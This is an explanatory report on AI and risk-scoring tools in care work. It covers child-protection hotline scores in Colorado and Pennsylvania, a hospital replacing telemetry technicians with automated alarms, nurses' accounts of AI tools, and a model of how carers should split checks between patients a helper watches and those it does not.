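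Safety reports from the 2025 study include three cases in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, a clinician misdiagnosed a child with a stomach ulcer, and another missed a positive test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. Korom and colleagues note that the tool didn't actively cause harm in any of the reported cases. But the reports can't show whether these clinicians would have rechecked their decisions without it.

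Shadow mode recorded the green signals that clinicians without the tool never saw, which makes a rough comparison possible. Researchers could take wrong diagnoses that the model had marked green and count how often clinicians in each group corrected them. If those who saw the green signal did so less often, the signal probably discouraged them from reconsidering. Researchers could run a stronger test by sending trained actors to the clinics with symptoms of illnesses that the model is known to miss, and comparing how often clinicians with and without AI Consult recognised them.

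## Child-protection hotlines: risk scores and scarce investigators

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year. They can't investigate every report, so staff must decide, often within minutes, which families to visit. A nurse rationing visits on a busy night makes a similar choice, but child-protection workers make theirs openly and under written guidelines. Dismissing the wrong report may leave a child in danger, while investigating needlessly may frighten a family and use up time that another child needed.

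*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes how one large Colorado county decides which reports to investigate. On weekday mornings, three or four teams of about five social workers go through the latest reports. One member looks up the family's records while another types notes, and after about 20 minutes the team agrees whether to send an investigator. The teams send one for about 30% of reports. Many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

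Since 2016, some agencies have also given these workers a computer-generated risk score for each child.

### What the score leaves out

The Colorado score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the chance of placement was under 0.5% for a child who scored 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. About 76% of the time, the model would rate a child who later went into foster care as riskier than one who didn't.

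Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score, but a family's records may go back many years. The think tank FREOPP, which favours such tools, argues that warning signs that seem minor individually can look very different together. The score summarises this history but includes nothing from the new report.

The table shows what this leaves for the workers to judge. Most of the examples come from *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), which uses transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado.

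| | What the score uses | What workers learn from the call or know themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The present concern | Nothing | A mother has injured her child in a fight, or a parent drives the child while drunk |
| The family's past | Earlier reports, investigations and placements | The agency has already dealt with the old problem, or a recent divorce has started a new one |
| The household | People linked to the child in the records | The child now spends part of the week with a new step-parent |
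| The person reporting | Nothing about the current caller | The caller is a doctor, or a parent in a custody dispute |

The score can therefore be high for a trivial report or low for an emergency. Colorado law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no record. It doesn't allow one when the new allegation falls short of abuse or neglect, no matter how long the family's record is.

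### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills tested the score between November 2020 and March 2022 on 2,832 reports naming 4,681 children. At each household's first report during the trial, a computer randomly assigned its scores to be shown to the team or hidden, and the assignment applied to any later reports. Teams heard the full report read aloud, looked up the score if it was available, and then discussed the case. They didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

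Teams investigated about the same share of children with and without the score. But children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment into an index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (statistically significant, p = 0.046), and all six components fell. The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. However, the researchers hadn't specified the index or the test of extreme cases in advance. Other ways of combining the visits gave similar but sometimes weaker results.

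An earlier draft, Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025), put the fall in injuries at 29%. The 2026 version doesn't explain the change. It mentions that an earlier draft included 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where workers didn't use the score, but excluding them would normally make the effect look larger. The county's technical partner also made mistakes in the randomisation. The researchers dropped 238 children whose original assignment the partner had overwritten, and adjusted for a second error that affected some groups of siblings.

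The trial is good evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, so it would be risky for another county to count on a 21% fall in injuries.

### Who was investigated

High-scoring children were no more likely to get an investigation when teams could see their scores, so the simplest explanation, that teams sent investigators to the children with the highest scores, doesn't hold. Many of these children already had an open case, and in the previous year investigators had visited 30% of those who scored 20, so another visit might have added little.

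Instead, the teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. A computer had assigned the households at random, so the two groups of children should have been in equal danger at the start. Among the children whom teams chose not to investigate, those whose teams had the score later came to less harm, so the score probably helped teams pick out the safer children more accurately. The difference was only marginally significant. It was largest for children who scored 20. Harm among those left uninvestigated was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams didn't have the score, and 0.1 above average when they did.

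Investigators' own findings support the same conclusion. They found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had a score, compared with 6% when teams had none. Investigators normally didn't see the score, so it probably didn't make them search harder.

Nearly all the reduction in harm came in complicated cases, those where the team's notes contained words such as "unclear", the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital for a reason that might suggest maltreatment. The score made almost no difference in simpler cases. It may have helped in complicated cases because it saved workers from piecing together the family's history, so they could think more about the new allegation.

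### What the discussion notes show

Grimon and Mills looked for signs of this shift in the teams' notes. They used a program to sort notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, then tested whether they could tell from the topics which teams had seen a score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then counted words that might show what workers were thinking about. With the score, teams mentioned siblings, other children or custody in 63% of cases, compared with 59% without it (p = 0.059). They used words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", in 69% of cases, compared with 65% (p = 0.039).

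These changes are only weak evidence that workers turned to information the score lacked. The list of time words also includes "past" and "history", which describe what the score summarises. Teams wrote down a score for each child, which could have led them to mention siblings more often without thinking harder about them. Notes also leave out much of what people say in a meeting.

In September 2022, the researchers proposed a more direct test in the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publish their plans. They especially wanted to know whether the score changed workers' attention to the severity of the current allegation, as shown by words suggesting an injury. The word counts in the 2026 paper cover family structure and time instead.

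The investigation results are more convincing. Teams made better choices without favouring higher scores, so they must have used other information as well, but the notes don't establish what it was.

### Workers who kept their first decision

The Douglas County transcripts show how easily workers can set a score aside. Eiermann and colleagues analysed 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The team could see a score for some of these reports. Workers first discussed the report and reached a provisional decision, then looked at the score, sometimes after guessing what it would be.

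If the score matched the workers' decision, they moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score clearly conflicted with their decision, they usually explained why the score was wrong. In one case of suspected neglect, the team had decided not to investigate and kept to that decision despite the child's score of 19. One worker pointed out that the child had food and soap and had eventually got home from school.

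The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. Both times, a high score led a team to do more for a child whose report it had planned to dismiss. In the first, the team had been unsure what had caused the child's cuts. The second report alleged sexual abuse, and workers had assumed that an existing case would deal with it.

The score seems to have mattered more in the other Colorado county, perhaps partly because teams there saw it before their discussion. Douglas County teams saw it when they had nearly finished, so it could overturn a decision but do little to shape the discussion. Letting people decide first protects them from wrong advice, as in the Kenyan clinics, but also makes good advice easier to dismiss. The two counties differed in other ways too, and nobody has directly tested the effect of the timing.

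### Allegheny County's automatic defaults

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar score since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report of what the law defines as abuse. The county uses the score for the remaining reports, which are mostly of neglect. These made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

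The county gives some scores more force than Colorado does. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the default decision is "investigate" if the score is 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the home. The default is "don't investigate" if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. In an early study, they overrode about a quarter of the high-risk ones.

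Before they had the risk score, workers investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Afterwards they investigated fewer of the lowest-risk reports and more of the highest-risk ones. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that missed cases and unnecessary investigations both became less common, judging by which children later went into foster care. The county's 2019 evaluation was less favourable, finding that accuracy may have fallen slightly on one measure.

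During the system's first year, a technical fault sometimes made it display the wrong score. This allowed a test of whether workers simply obeyed the score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Workers could see the family's records and knew what the caller had said, so they had grounds to doubt a score that didn't fit. Most of the medical students who prescribed with faulty software didn't check it, although they could have.

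This is reassuring, but it comes from the first year, when everyone was used to working without a score. In later interviews, some workers said they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it.

### The Northampton trial

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received either the usual records alone or the records plus a risk score.

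With the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services, and more of them went into foster care. Little changed for children at lower risk. Fewer children had a new maltreatment report afterwards.

The workers in Colorado used the score without favouring high-scoring children, while the supervisors in Northampton seem to have acted on it more directly. The supervisors were also making a different decision. In Colorado, a long record might mean that another investigation would add little, but a supervisor in Northampton may conclude from the same record that the family needs more help or that the child isn't safe at home.

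The fall in new reports is encouraging but doesn't show that harm fell, partly because a child in foster care has less contact with the parents someone might otherwise report. Grimon and Mills also found that new reports were a poor guide to children's safety. In their trial, the score had no clear effect on new reports even though hospital visits for harm fell.

### Whether low-scored children lost attention

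Evidence on whether child-protection workers neglect children with low risk scores differs from county to county. We might expect such neglect because radiologists spend less time on scans with low AI scores.

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found the clearest fall in investigations outside Allegheny. They studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the risk score only in the morning. When teams had the score, they investigated fewer low-risk reports but did not investigate more high-risk ones. The effect was modest and faded over time.

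This study provides much weaker evidence than the randomised trials. Its abstract describes a comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before and after the score arrived, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. Morning and afternoon teams also handled somewhat different reports. Vaithianathan, who helped develop the Colorado scores, is an author of both this study and the latest Allegheny one.

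| Study | How workers used the score | Children with high scores | Children with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | As information, before discussion | No more investigations | No clear overall change |
| Baron and colleagues | As information for supervisors | More services and foster care | Little change |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | As information, in morning meetings | No more investigations | Fewer investigations at first |
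| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | With defaults for some high and low scores | More investigations | Fewer investigations |

Investigations of low-scored children fell most where the agency had made dismissal the default. A nurse's visit is usually a benefit in itself, but a family that doesn't need an investigation is better off without one. The drop would be harmful if workers missed more children in danger, and none of these studies shows that they did.

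Workers could have overlooked some children, though. The Allegheny study counts a missed case only if the child later goes into foster care. A child whom workers dismiss and nobody reports again could suffer for years without being counted. Some of these children appear in hospital records, but neglect often doesn't lead to a hospital visit.

The teams in the Colorado trial still discussed every report in the study, whatever the score, so several people considered the caller's account even when a child scored low. Discussions were about a minute shorter when teams had the score, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that families without scores lost out on days when more of the other families had them, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

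### The critics' case

The most serious objection is that these scores measure how much contact a family has had with the government as well as how much danger a child is in. Douglas County's model uses records of public benefits. Allegheny County's uses a data warehouse that covers earlier child-protection cases and a range of other county services. A poor family that relies on public help will have many such records, while a richer family with the same problems can pay for a private therapist and have almost none. If workers then investigate the poor family more often, the investigations add to its record and may raise its next score.

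Grimon and Mills's results partly support this concern. They calculated that if the Colorado county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score. They found no sign that this would have reduced harm to those children more than workers using the score did. In the trial, workers' judgement prevented the extra investigations, but it might not in an agency that pressed its staff to follow the score.

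Records can also be misleading or wrong. Douglas County workers often doubted reports from divorcing parents, yet each report can become part of a family's history. In one case, they thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. Allegheny County stopped predicting whether someone would report a family again, partly because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

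Families have little chance to correct such mistakes. The Associated Press found that families in Allegheny County and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores. In discussion groups described in the county's 2024 summary, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and charity staff were mostly negative about such tools. They worried about surveillance and racism, and some thought the money should go to families instead. The county says many of these concerns don't appear justified.

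The evidence on race mostly favours the scores, at least compared with workers deciding alone. Before Allegheny County introduced its score, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the score narrowed this gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in foster-care placements. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the Northampton score widened racial disparities.

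In the Colorado trial, when workers did not have the risk scores, Black children with below-median scores were far more likely to be investigated than other children with below-median scores. (The gap is 60 percentage points in the paper's text but 43 in its table.) When workers had the scores, the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

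A narrower racial gap doesn't fully resolve the objection of critics who think the agency already investigates too many poor families. In Allegheny County, most of the change came among high-risk reports, which the system sends for investigation by default. The gap could have narrowed because workers investigated more white children, without investigating fewer Black children.

### Why attention moved here

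The Colorado trial gives better evidence of reallocation than the studies of ward sensors or night cameras. The number of investigations stayed about the same, but more of them went to children who were hurt or in danger. The score probably helped workers make better use of the same meeting and the same number of investigators. It doesn't seem to have freed much time.

One reason is that people still decided every case. No report was dismissed because of its score alone, so a worker who heard something alarming in the call could act on it even if the child scored 1. A supervisor and several colleagues were also present, which makes it harder for one tired person to accept a score without thinking.

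The other reason is that the score was based on different information from what the workers had. A ward sensor takes some of the same readings as a nurse, and a mammography program examines the same image as the radiologist, so a human check can seem repetitive when the helper finds nothing wrong. The risk model hasn't used the caller's account, so workers who know this have a clear reason to keep reading it even when the score is low.

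This doesn't guarantee a good result, since the Douglas County teams had a similar score and mostly carried on as before. But it does suggest caution about giving the model more information. A newer system could use a language model to read the call as well as the records, and would probably predict danger more accurately. But workers would be checking a judgement based on much of the same evidence as their own, and they might pay less attention to the call. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information for the workers alone may have helped the Colorado teams by reminding them that their own judgement still mattered.

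## Hospitals that replace human watchers

In the Colorado trial, the number of investigations stayed about the same, and the risk score affected which children got one. An employer can also use new technology to manage with fewer people. The Swedish municipalities with night cameras mostly kept their staff and avoided hiring more, but a hospital in Ohio is now phasing out the people who watch its patients' heart rhythms. When a hospital does this, its managers decide whether any of the time saved goes to patients.

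### The decision in Springfield

In telemetry, electrodes on a patient's chest send the heart rhythm to a screen elsewhere in the hospital, where a technician watches it and tells the nurse if something goes wrong. In late November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* that Mercy Health's Springfield Regional Medical Center would replace dozens of telemetry technicians with technology. The hospital had told the *Springfield News-Sun*, which broke the story, that it was upgrading its monitoring "to bring critical information closer to the bedside".

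The technicians do more than watch screens. Mercy Health's advertisement for the job in Springfield, *Telemetry Monitor Technician*, also lists helping nurses with patient care, fetching supplies, taking specimens to the laboratory, collecting blood and doing clerical work. A monitoring system can't fetch supplies or carry specimens, so nurses will have to do these jobs unless the hospital gives them to someone else.

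A representative of SEIU District 1199, the technicians' union, told a local television station that it was meeting the hospital's administrators to "determine next steps" for the people affected. Wilkins quotes no union objection to the technology itself. The warnings about false alarms, internet outages, cyberattacks and automation bias are Wilkins's own, and the prediction that nurses will have more work comes from a Facebook commenter who had spoken to several nurses at the hospital. These fears are reasonable, but they aren't evidence of what has happened in Springfield.

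### The old and new paths of an alarm

The Springfield hospital belongs to Bon Secours Mercy Health, a Catholic group that signed a ten-year agreement with the equipment maker Philips in July 2024. MedCity News' *What Bon Secours' 10-Year Partnership with Philips Hopes to Achieve* describes a plan to install the same monitoring system in all 49 of the group's hospitals within three years. That system is probably what is replacing the technicians, although the hospital's quoted statement doesn't name it.

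| | With a technician | With alarms on nurses' phones |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alarm first | The technician | The patient's nurse, on a phone that also shows the heart rhythm |
| Who sorts out false alarms | The technician | Software removes some, and the nurse judges the rest |
| What happens if the nurse is busy | The technician can call someone else | The system passes the alarm to someone else |
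| Who notices a change that sets off no alarm | The technician, if watching that patient | Anyone who happens to look at the readings |
| How the rhythm gets into the patient's record | Staff copy or scan it | The system adds it automatically |

Sending alarms directly to nurses removes a phone call, so a nurse who is free could reach the patient sooner. But the technician also protected nurses from interruptions. A nurse washing one patient may now have to stop and look at another's heart rhythm, even if a loose electrode caused the alarm.

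Losing the technician matters most when a patient's rhythm changes without setting off an alarm. Part of the Springfield technicians' job is to report changes from a patient's usual rhythm. A nurse on the Dutch ward with wearable sensors wanted someone else to do this kind of watching.

### How much of the system is AI

Wilkins writes that AI will replace the technicians, but the hospital's quoted statement mentions only "patient monitoring technology". Most of what the Bon Secours executives described doesn't need AI, since a system can follow simple rules to send an alarm to a phone or pass it on when nobody answers. Jodi Pahl, the group's chief nursing officer, told MedCity News that "the intelligence behind the pipes" would help identify nuisance alarms. That phrase could mean a model trained on past alarms or a set of fixed rules.

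The group's plans also predate most hospitals' use of language models. HIT Consultant (2022) describes the group's earlier project to bring nurses' calls, messages, alerts and alarms into one communication system. Springfield clearly replaced human watchers with technology, so the doubt is only about whether AI took their jobs.

The software's effect on patients depends on how often it hides a real emergency and how many false alarms it lets through, whether or not it uses AI.

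### How many alarms would reach the nurses

Without good filtering, the nurses could get more alarms than they can manage. *SHHHH* (Eisenhauer, 2020) describes remote technicians at another hospital group called Mercy, based in Missouri, who handled about 1.7 million alarms a month from about 800 patients. That is about 71 alarms per patient per day, most of them clinically irrelevant. A nurse with four such patients would get an alarm about every five minutes. If software removed 90% of them, the nurse would still get about 14 in a 12-hour shift.

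Suppose a ward has 40 monitored patients and ten nurses on each 12-hour shift. Automatic records save each nurse 15 minutes a shift, or five hours a day across the ward. If software removes 90% of the alarms and nurses spend a minute on each of the rest, the remaining alarms take about 4.7 hours a day and cancel nearly all of the saving. If it removes 97%, they take 1.4 hours, which leaves a net saving of 3.6 hours a day.

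The minutes in this example are invented, and the ward might have fewer alarms than the Missouri hospitals. The calculation also leaves out the time a nurse needs to return to an interrupted task. But if the ward had one technician on duty around the clock, it would lose 24 hours of technician work a day in either case. Nurses could therefore gain time even though patients had lost someone watching over them.

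### Hospitals that kept their technicians

Other hospitals have combined software with human watchers. At the Cleveland Clinic, about a dozen technicians watched 1,100 to 1,200 patients at a time, or nearly 100 each, according to the clinic's *Advanced technology and innovative staffing push the envelope in cardiac monitoring*. An algorithm pointed out problems to them.

The clinic also stopped monitoring low-risk patients so that the technicians could concentrate on the others. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue, saves lives* reports that the unit's rate of accurately detecting an impending cardiac arrest and notifying staff later rose from 79% to 84%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that technicians do better than alarms sent to nurses' phones, because the clinic didn't compare the two. The clinic was also testing equipment that would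 let fewer technicians watch more patients, so a hospital can keep using human watchers but employ fewer of them.

UCHealth's *Centralized sitter model supports patient safety* indicates how much other work such a team does. Technicians at UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, reviewed more than 13 million alarms from an average of 850 patients a day. They also took over 1.7 million phone calls about patients starting or finishing telemetry. A hospital that removes its technicians has to make these calls unnecessary or find someone else to answer them.

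A hospital can use the Philips system without removing its technicians. A Philips executive told MedCity News that the system could send the same information to central monitoring units as well as phones. Springfield's managers could presumably have given nurses the phones and kept at least some of the technicians.

### What nurses told the AI Now Institute

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, looked at a wider range of tools in *AI Comes for Nursing* (2026). Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses, reviewed industry and news sources, and refined their findings in a workshop. They listed the AI tools a nurse might encounter in a typical day and examined three in detail: the scheduling program Timpani, the patient-monitoring device Oxevision and the charting tools of the health records company Epic.

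Wells and Park begin with Susan, an invented nurse whose night shift combines the experiences of real ones. She had asked for the night off, but could find nobody with the power to override the AI schedule. While she is checking a patient in Room 403, a virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns sends her to Room 412, where someone is at risk of falling. Later she checks AI-generated summaries and orders for mistakes. A separate "AI nurse", a program meant to help patients go home, can't understand one man's accent, and he throws a shoe at the screen.

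Susan's move from Room 403 to Room 412 is the kind of shift in attention a helper is supposed to produce, and it could prevent a fall. Whether it was the right choice depends on what the patient in Room 403 needed, which the virtual nurse may not have known. Correcting the summaries raises the same problem as checking AI-drafted replies to patients.

The scheduling complaints may matter more, because a schedule determines how much attention a ward's staff can give. 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the study, reports that unionised nurses said Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. People make bad schedules too, so these examples don't show that the software does worse on average. But Susan couldn't find anyone able to change her schedule, whereas a nurse can argue with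 a manager about a bad one.

The AI Now Institute doesn't present its healthcare research as neutral. *Expanding our AI and healthcare portfolio* describes the research as "action-oriented", with worker dignity and democratic accountability among its concerns. Wells and Park argue that hospitals are adopting AI haphazardly, at significant risk to workers and patients, and that it isn't enough to ask whether a tool works technically. Their study is useful for finding problems that hospitals may not advertise, but it can't show how common those problems are or how often the tools help. Susan's shift is a composite and probably contains more trouble than most real ones.

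### The case for the new technology

Hospitals have good reasons to want these systems. Nurses at Bon Secours had to copy heart rhythms into patients' records, which Pahl compared to "playing kindergarten". The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* describes Epic's tests of tools that suggest entries for the nurse's record and fill them in beforehand. If these entries are accurate, a nurse could spend less of the shift at a computer without losing any contact with patients.

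Faster access to readings can also help. Nurses at the Cleveland Clinic once had to wait for a shared printer before they could examine their patients' heart rhythms, and sometimes didn't come back to record them. According to the clinic's *Technology is improving accessibility to patient vitals*, a nurse with four or five patients can now interpret all their rhythms in about ten minutes. The clinic also kept its central technicians as extra watchers.

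Many nurses are also choosing to use AI. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32% now use it every day, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks. Busy nurses often leave out patient teaching, so help with it could be valuable, but the figure doesn't show whether patients are getting more of it.

Another argument is that hospitals can't find enough staff. OR Manager's *Advance of AI in nursing prompts safety, autonomy concerns* (2025) cites an estimate of 190,000 nursing job openings a year in the United States through 2032. Wells and Park call the nursing shortage a myth and point to rapid growth in healthcare jobs. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, because openings include jobs that hospitals fill after someone leaves, and job growth across healthcare doesn't help a hospital that can't recruit nurses for its night shifts.

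If a hospital can't find anyone to watch the screens, even a mediocre monitoring system may be much better than having no one watching. In Springfield, however, the hospital is removing posts that are filled. It would need to show that the new system does better than those technicians, or that it frees money or time for something patients need more.

### Who decides where the time goes

Philips (2024) promised that its agreement with Bon Secours would reduce costs and give staff more time with patients. Both are possible if the equipment becomes cheaper to run. But a hospital can't stop paying for an hour of staff time and also give that hour to patients. Bon Secours Mercy Health's *Newsroom* describes Pahl and a finance executive speaking at a conference about "cost-saving strategies in patient monitoring". Savings can keep other services open, so an interest in them doesn't mean the group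 cares only about money. Still, unless the hospital decides beforehand to reserve the saved time for patients, managers under financial pressure will probably use it to employ fewer people.

A hospital could protect the time by promising to keep the total hours of care per patient unchanged for a year or two. For example, it could move technicians to bedside jobs, since they already help nurses with patients. But in the staffing studies, more support staff mostly made no difference to missed care, so these hours wouldn't fully substitute for more time with a registered nurse. Spending the technicians' wages on nurses instead would buy fewer hours, because nurses are paid more.

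Bon Secours brought in different tools and let its nurses choose between them, Pahl says in TechTarget's *How a provider-tech collab aims to refine patient monitoring*. That is better than buying a system the nurses dislike, but choosing a monitor is different from deciding whether to keep the people who watch it.

Some nurses want a say in these decisions too. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) is an interview with the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, who discusses the work that new tools can add to a shift. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital have won protections on AI in their contract. *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that a union blamed AI after Montefiore Medical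 Center laid off 12 of its members. A contract can make managers negotiate before they cut posts. But unions have a duty to protect their members' jobs, including jobs that a machine could do better, so patients need evidence from both unions and managers.

### Figures a hospital should publish

To show that it had moved attention to patients who needed it, a hospital would need to publish at least these figures for the same wards before and after the change.

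| Figure | If attention moved to patients | If the hospital removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours per patient per day, for each type of job including technicians | The total stays about the same, with more hours at the bedside | The total falls, with no increase at the bedside |
| Alarms reaching each nurse per shift, and the share that needed action | Few alarms, most of them real | Many alarms, most of them false |
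| Time until someone reaches a patient in a real emergency | Shorter, including on busy nights | Longer, at least when nurses are busy |
| Dangerous heart rhythms to which nobody responded | No more than before | More than before |
| Bedside time and missed care, for patients with and without heart monitors | More time and less missed care, especially for the neediest | Less time or more missed care |

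The first figure is the easiest to produce, since the hospital already has to pay its staff, and the most likely to reveal a loss that nurses' own reports would miss. Pahl told TechTarget that the new system would record how many alarms sound and how long staff take to respond, which should supply much of the second and third.

Finding missed emergencies is harder, because the software may have hidden the alarm. If one hidden alarm in 10,000 were a real emergency, a random check of 1,000 hidden alarms would find no emergencies about 90% of the time. The hospital should also check the stored readings of patients whose hearts stopped or who went unexpectedly to intensive care for earlier warnings.

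Detailed records could make the nurses feel watched. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals described tracking of their behaviour. If managers judged individual nurses by how quickly they answered alarms, they might hurry to false alarms and cut short conversations that no system records. Publishing response times for whole wards would reduce this pressure.

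Bon Secours is unusually well placed to test the change. According to TechTarget, the group tried the system in two hospitals, divided the rest into three regions and planned which hospitals would get it first. Bon Secours could compare hospitals that already had the system with those still waiting, and pool data on rare emergencies from all 49. The order depended partly on the age of the equipment, so the comparison would be less reliable than a randomised trial. It would also have to separate hospitals that kept their technicians from those that removed them, because the benefits of better equipment could hide any harm from losing the people who watched it.

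## How much checking is worth its cost

Figures on bedside time and missed care could show that nurses were checking monitored patients less. To judge whether they were checking too little, someone also has to work out how often a carer with limited time should check a patient whom a machine is also watching.

### Complacency needs a standard

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed problem isn't evidence of complacency unless we know the best schedule of checks and can show that the person checked less often than it required. They also disliked the word "complacency" because using it blames the person for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes this passage in its article *Complacency*.

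In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, the best schedule for monitoring a partly automated flight simulation was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied their model to an earlier experiment, they found that people with consistently reliable automation had monitored it inefficiently but improved over time. They concluded that this didn't fit complacency, presumably because growing trust in the machine should have made the monitoring worse. But the improvement doesn't rule out complacency, since people who trust a machine too much at first could also improve.

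Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, keeps the term "complacency" but explains it through attention. It attributes complacency to the person, the situation and the automation acting together. This largely answers the complaint that the term blames the person, since a crowded shift or a badly designed screen can make a conscientious nurse complacent. But the review still provides no standard for how much checking is enough. A nurse who moves attention from a monitored patient to an unmonitored one fits the pattern it describes and may still be doing the right thing.

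Aerossurance also describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to drop the label and ask whether the person missed a risk or saw it and accepted it. Overstretched carers have to accept some risks, because every check on one patient leaves less time for another.

### A ward with thirty patients

In a hypothetical ward, one carer looks after 30 patients, each with a 5% chance of a serious unmet need during the shift. The carer has time to check 20 of them, and a check always finds the need if there is one. Without AI, ten patients go unchecked, so the carer misses an average of 0.5 needs per shift.

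The ward then gets a helper that covers 20 of the patients. The carer checks the ten uncovered patients first and spends the other ten checks on covered ones. Only ten patients depend on the helper alone. If the helper catches 90% of needs, 0.05 needs per shift go unnoticed, compared with 0.25 if it catches 50%.

Suppose the hospital then halves the carer's time, as it might cut posts after buying new monitors. The carer uses all ten remaining checks on uncovered patients, and nobody checks the other 20.

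| Missed needs per shift | 20 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Helper that catches 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Helper that catches 90% | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The cut cancels the whole benefit of the weaker helper, but patients with the better one are still much safer than they were before it arrived.

The result is different if the hospital moves the ten checks to an understaffed ward with no helper, where they would find 0.5 needs per shift. The first ward would then miss 0.05 more needs per shift with the better helper and 0.25 more with the weaker one, so the move helps patients overall in either case.

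If a check takes ten minutes, a carer spends an average of 3.3 hours checking uncovered patients to find one need. Among patients covered by the weaker helper, it takes 6.7 hours to find a need the helper missed, and with the better helper it takes 33 hours. Spending 33 hours to find one patient in serious trouble may still be worthwhile, but not while uncovered patients are waiting.

This order depends on the patients being equally ill, but many wards would give the helper to their sickest patients. If each covered patient had a 15% chance of a serious need, each would have a 7.5% chance of having one that the weaker helper missed, compared with 5% for an uncovered patient. The carer should then check the covered patients first. With the better helper, the chance would be 1.5%, so the uncovered patients should still come first.

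The helper's catch rate also has to be calculated over all serious needs, including those it can't detect. A sensor might catch 90% of dangerous changes in breathing and heart rate, but if these made up only half of patients' serious needs, it would catch only 45% of the total. After the cut in staff, this ward would miss 0.55 needs per shift, slightly more than before it had the sensor, while a manager who relied on the 90% figure would expect it to miss 0.1.

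Moray and Inagaki's point about blame applies even to a carer who follows the best schedule perfectly. With the better helper and 20 checks, that carer still misses a need about once every 20 shifts. An investigator who looked only at that shift would find a patient in trouble and no record of a check.

### Learning how good the helper is

The right number of carers depends on which helper the ward has, and the staff may not know which one it is. Both helpers will seem to work well, because most patients have no serious need and on most shifts nobody notices a missed need.

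Random checks can reveal the difference. If the carer checks ten covered patients at random each shift, 20 shifts of checks should find about one missed need with the better helper and about five with the weaker one. Four shifts would be too few, because even with the weaker helper the checks would find no missed needs more than a third of the time.

This works only if the carer chooses patients at random. If she checked only the covered patients who looked unwell, she would probably find more needs, but she couldn't tell from those checks how often the helper fails among the rest.

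If nobody checks covered patients, nobody can tell which helper the ward has until patients come to harm. Even counting the harm might not show which one it is, because after the cut in staff, the ward with the weaker helper would miss 0.5 needs per shift, as many as before it had a helper. Its managers could see that the figure hadn't changed and conclude that they had saved half the carer's time with no downside.

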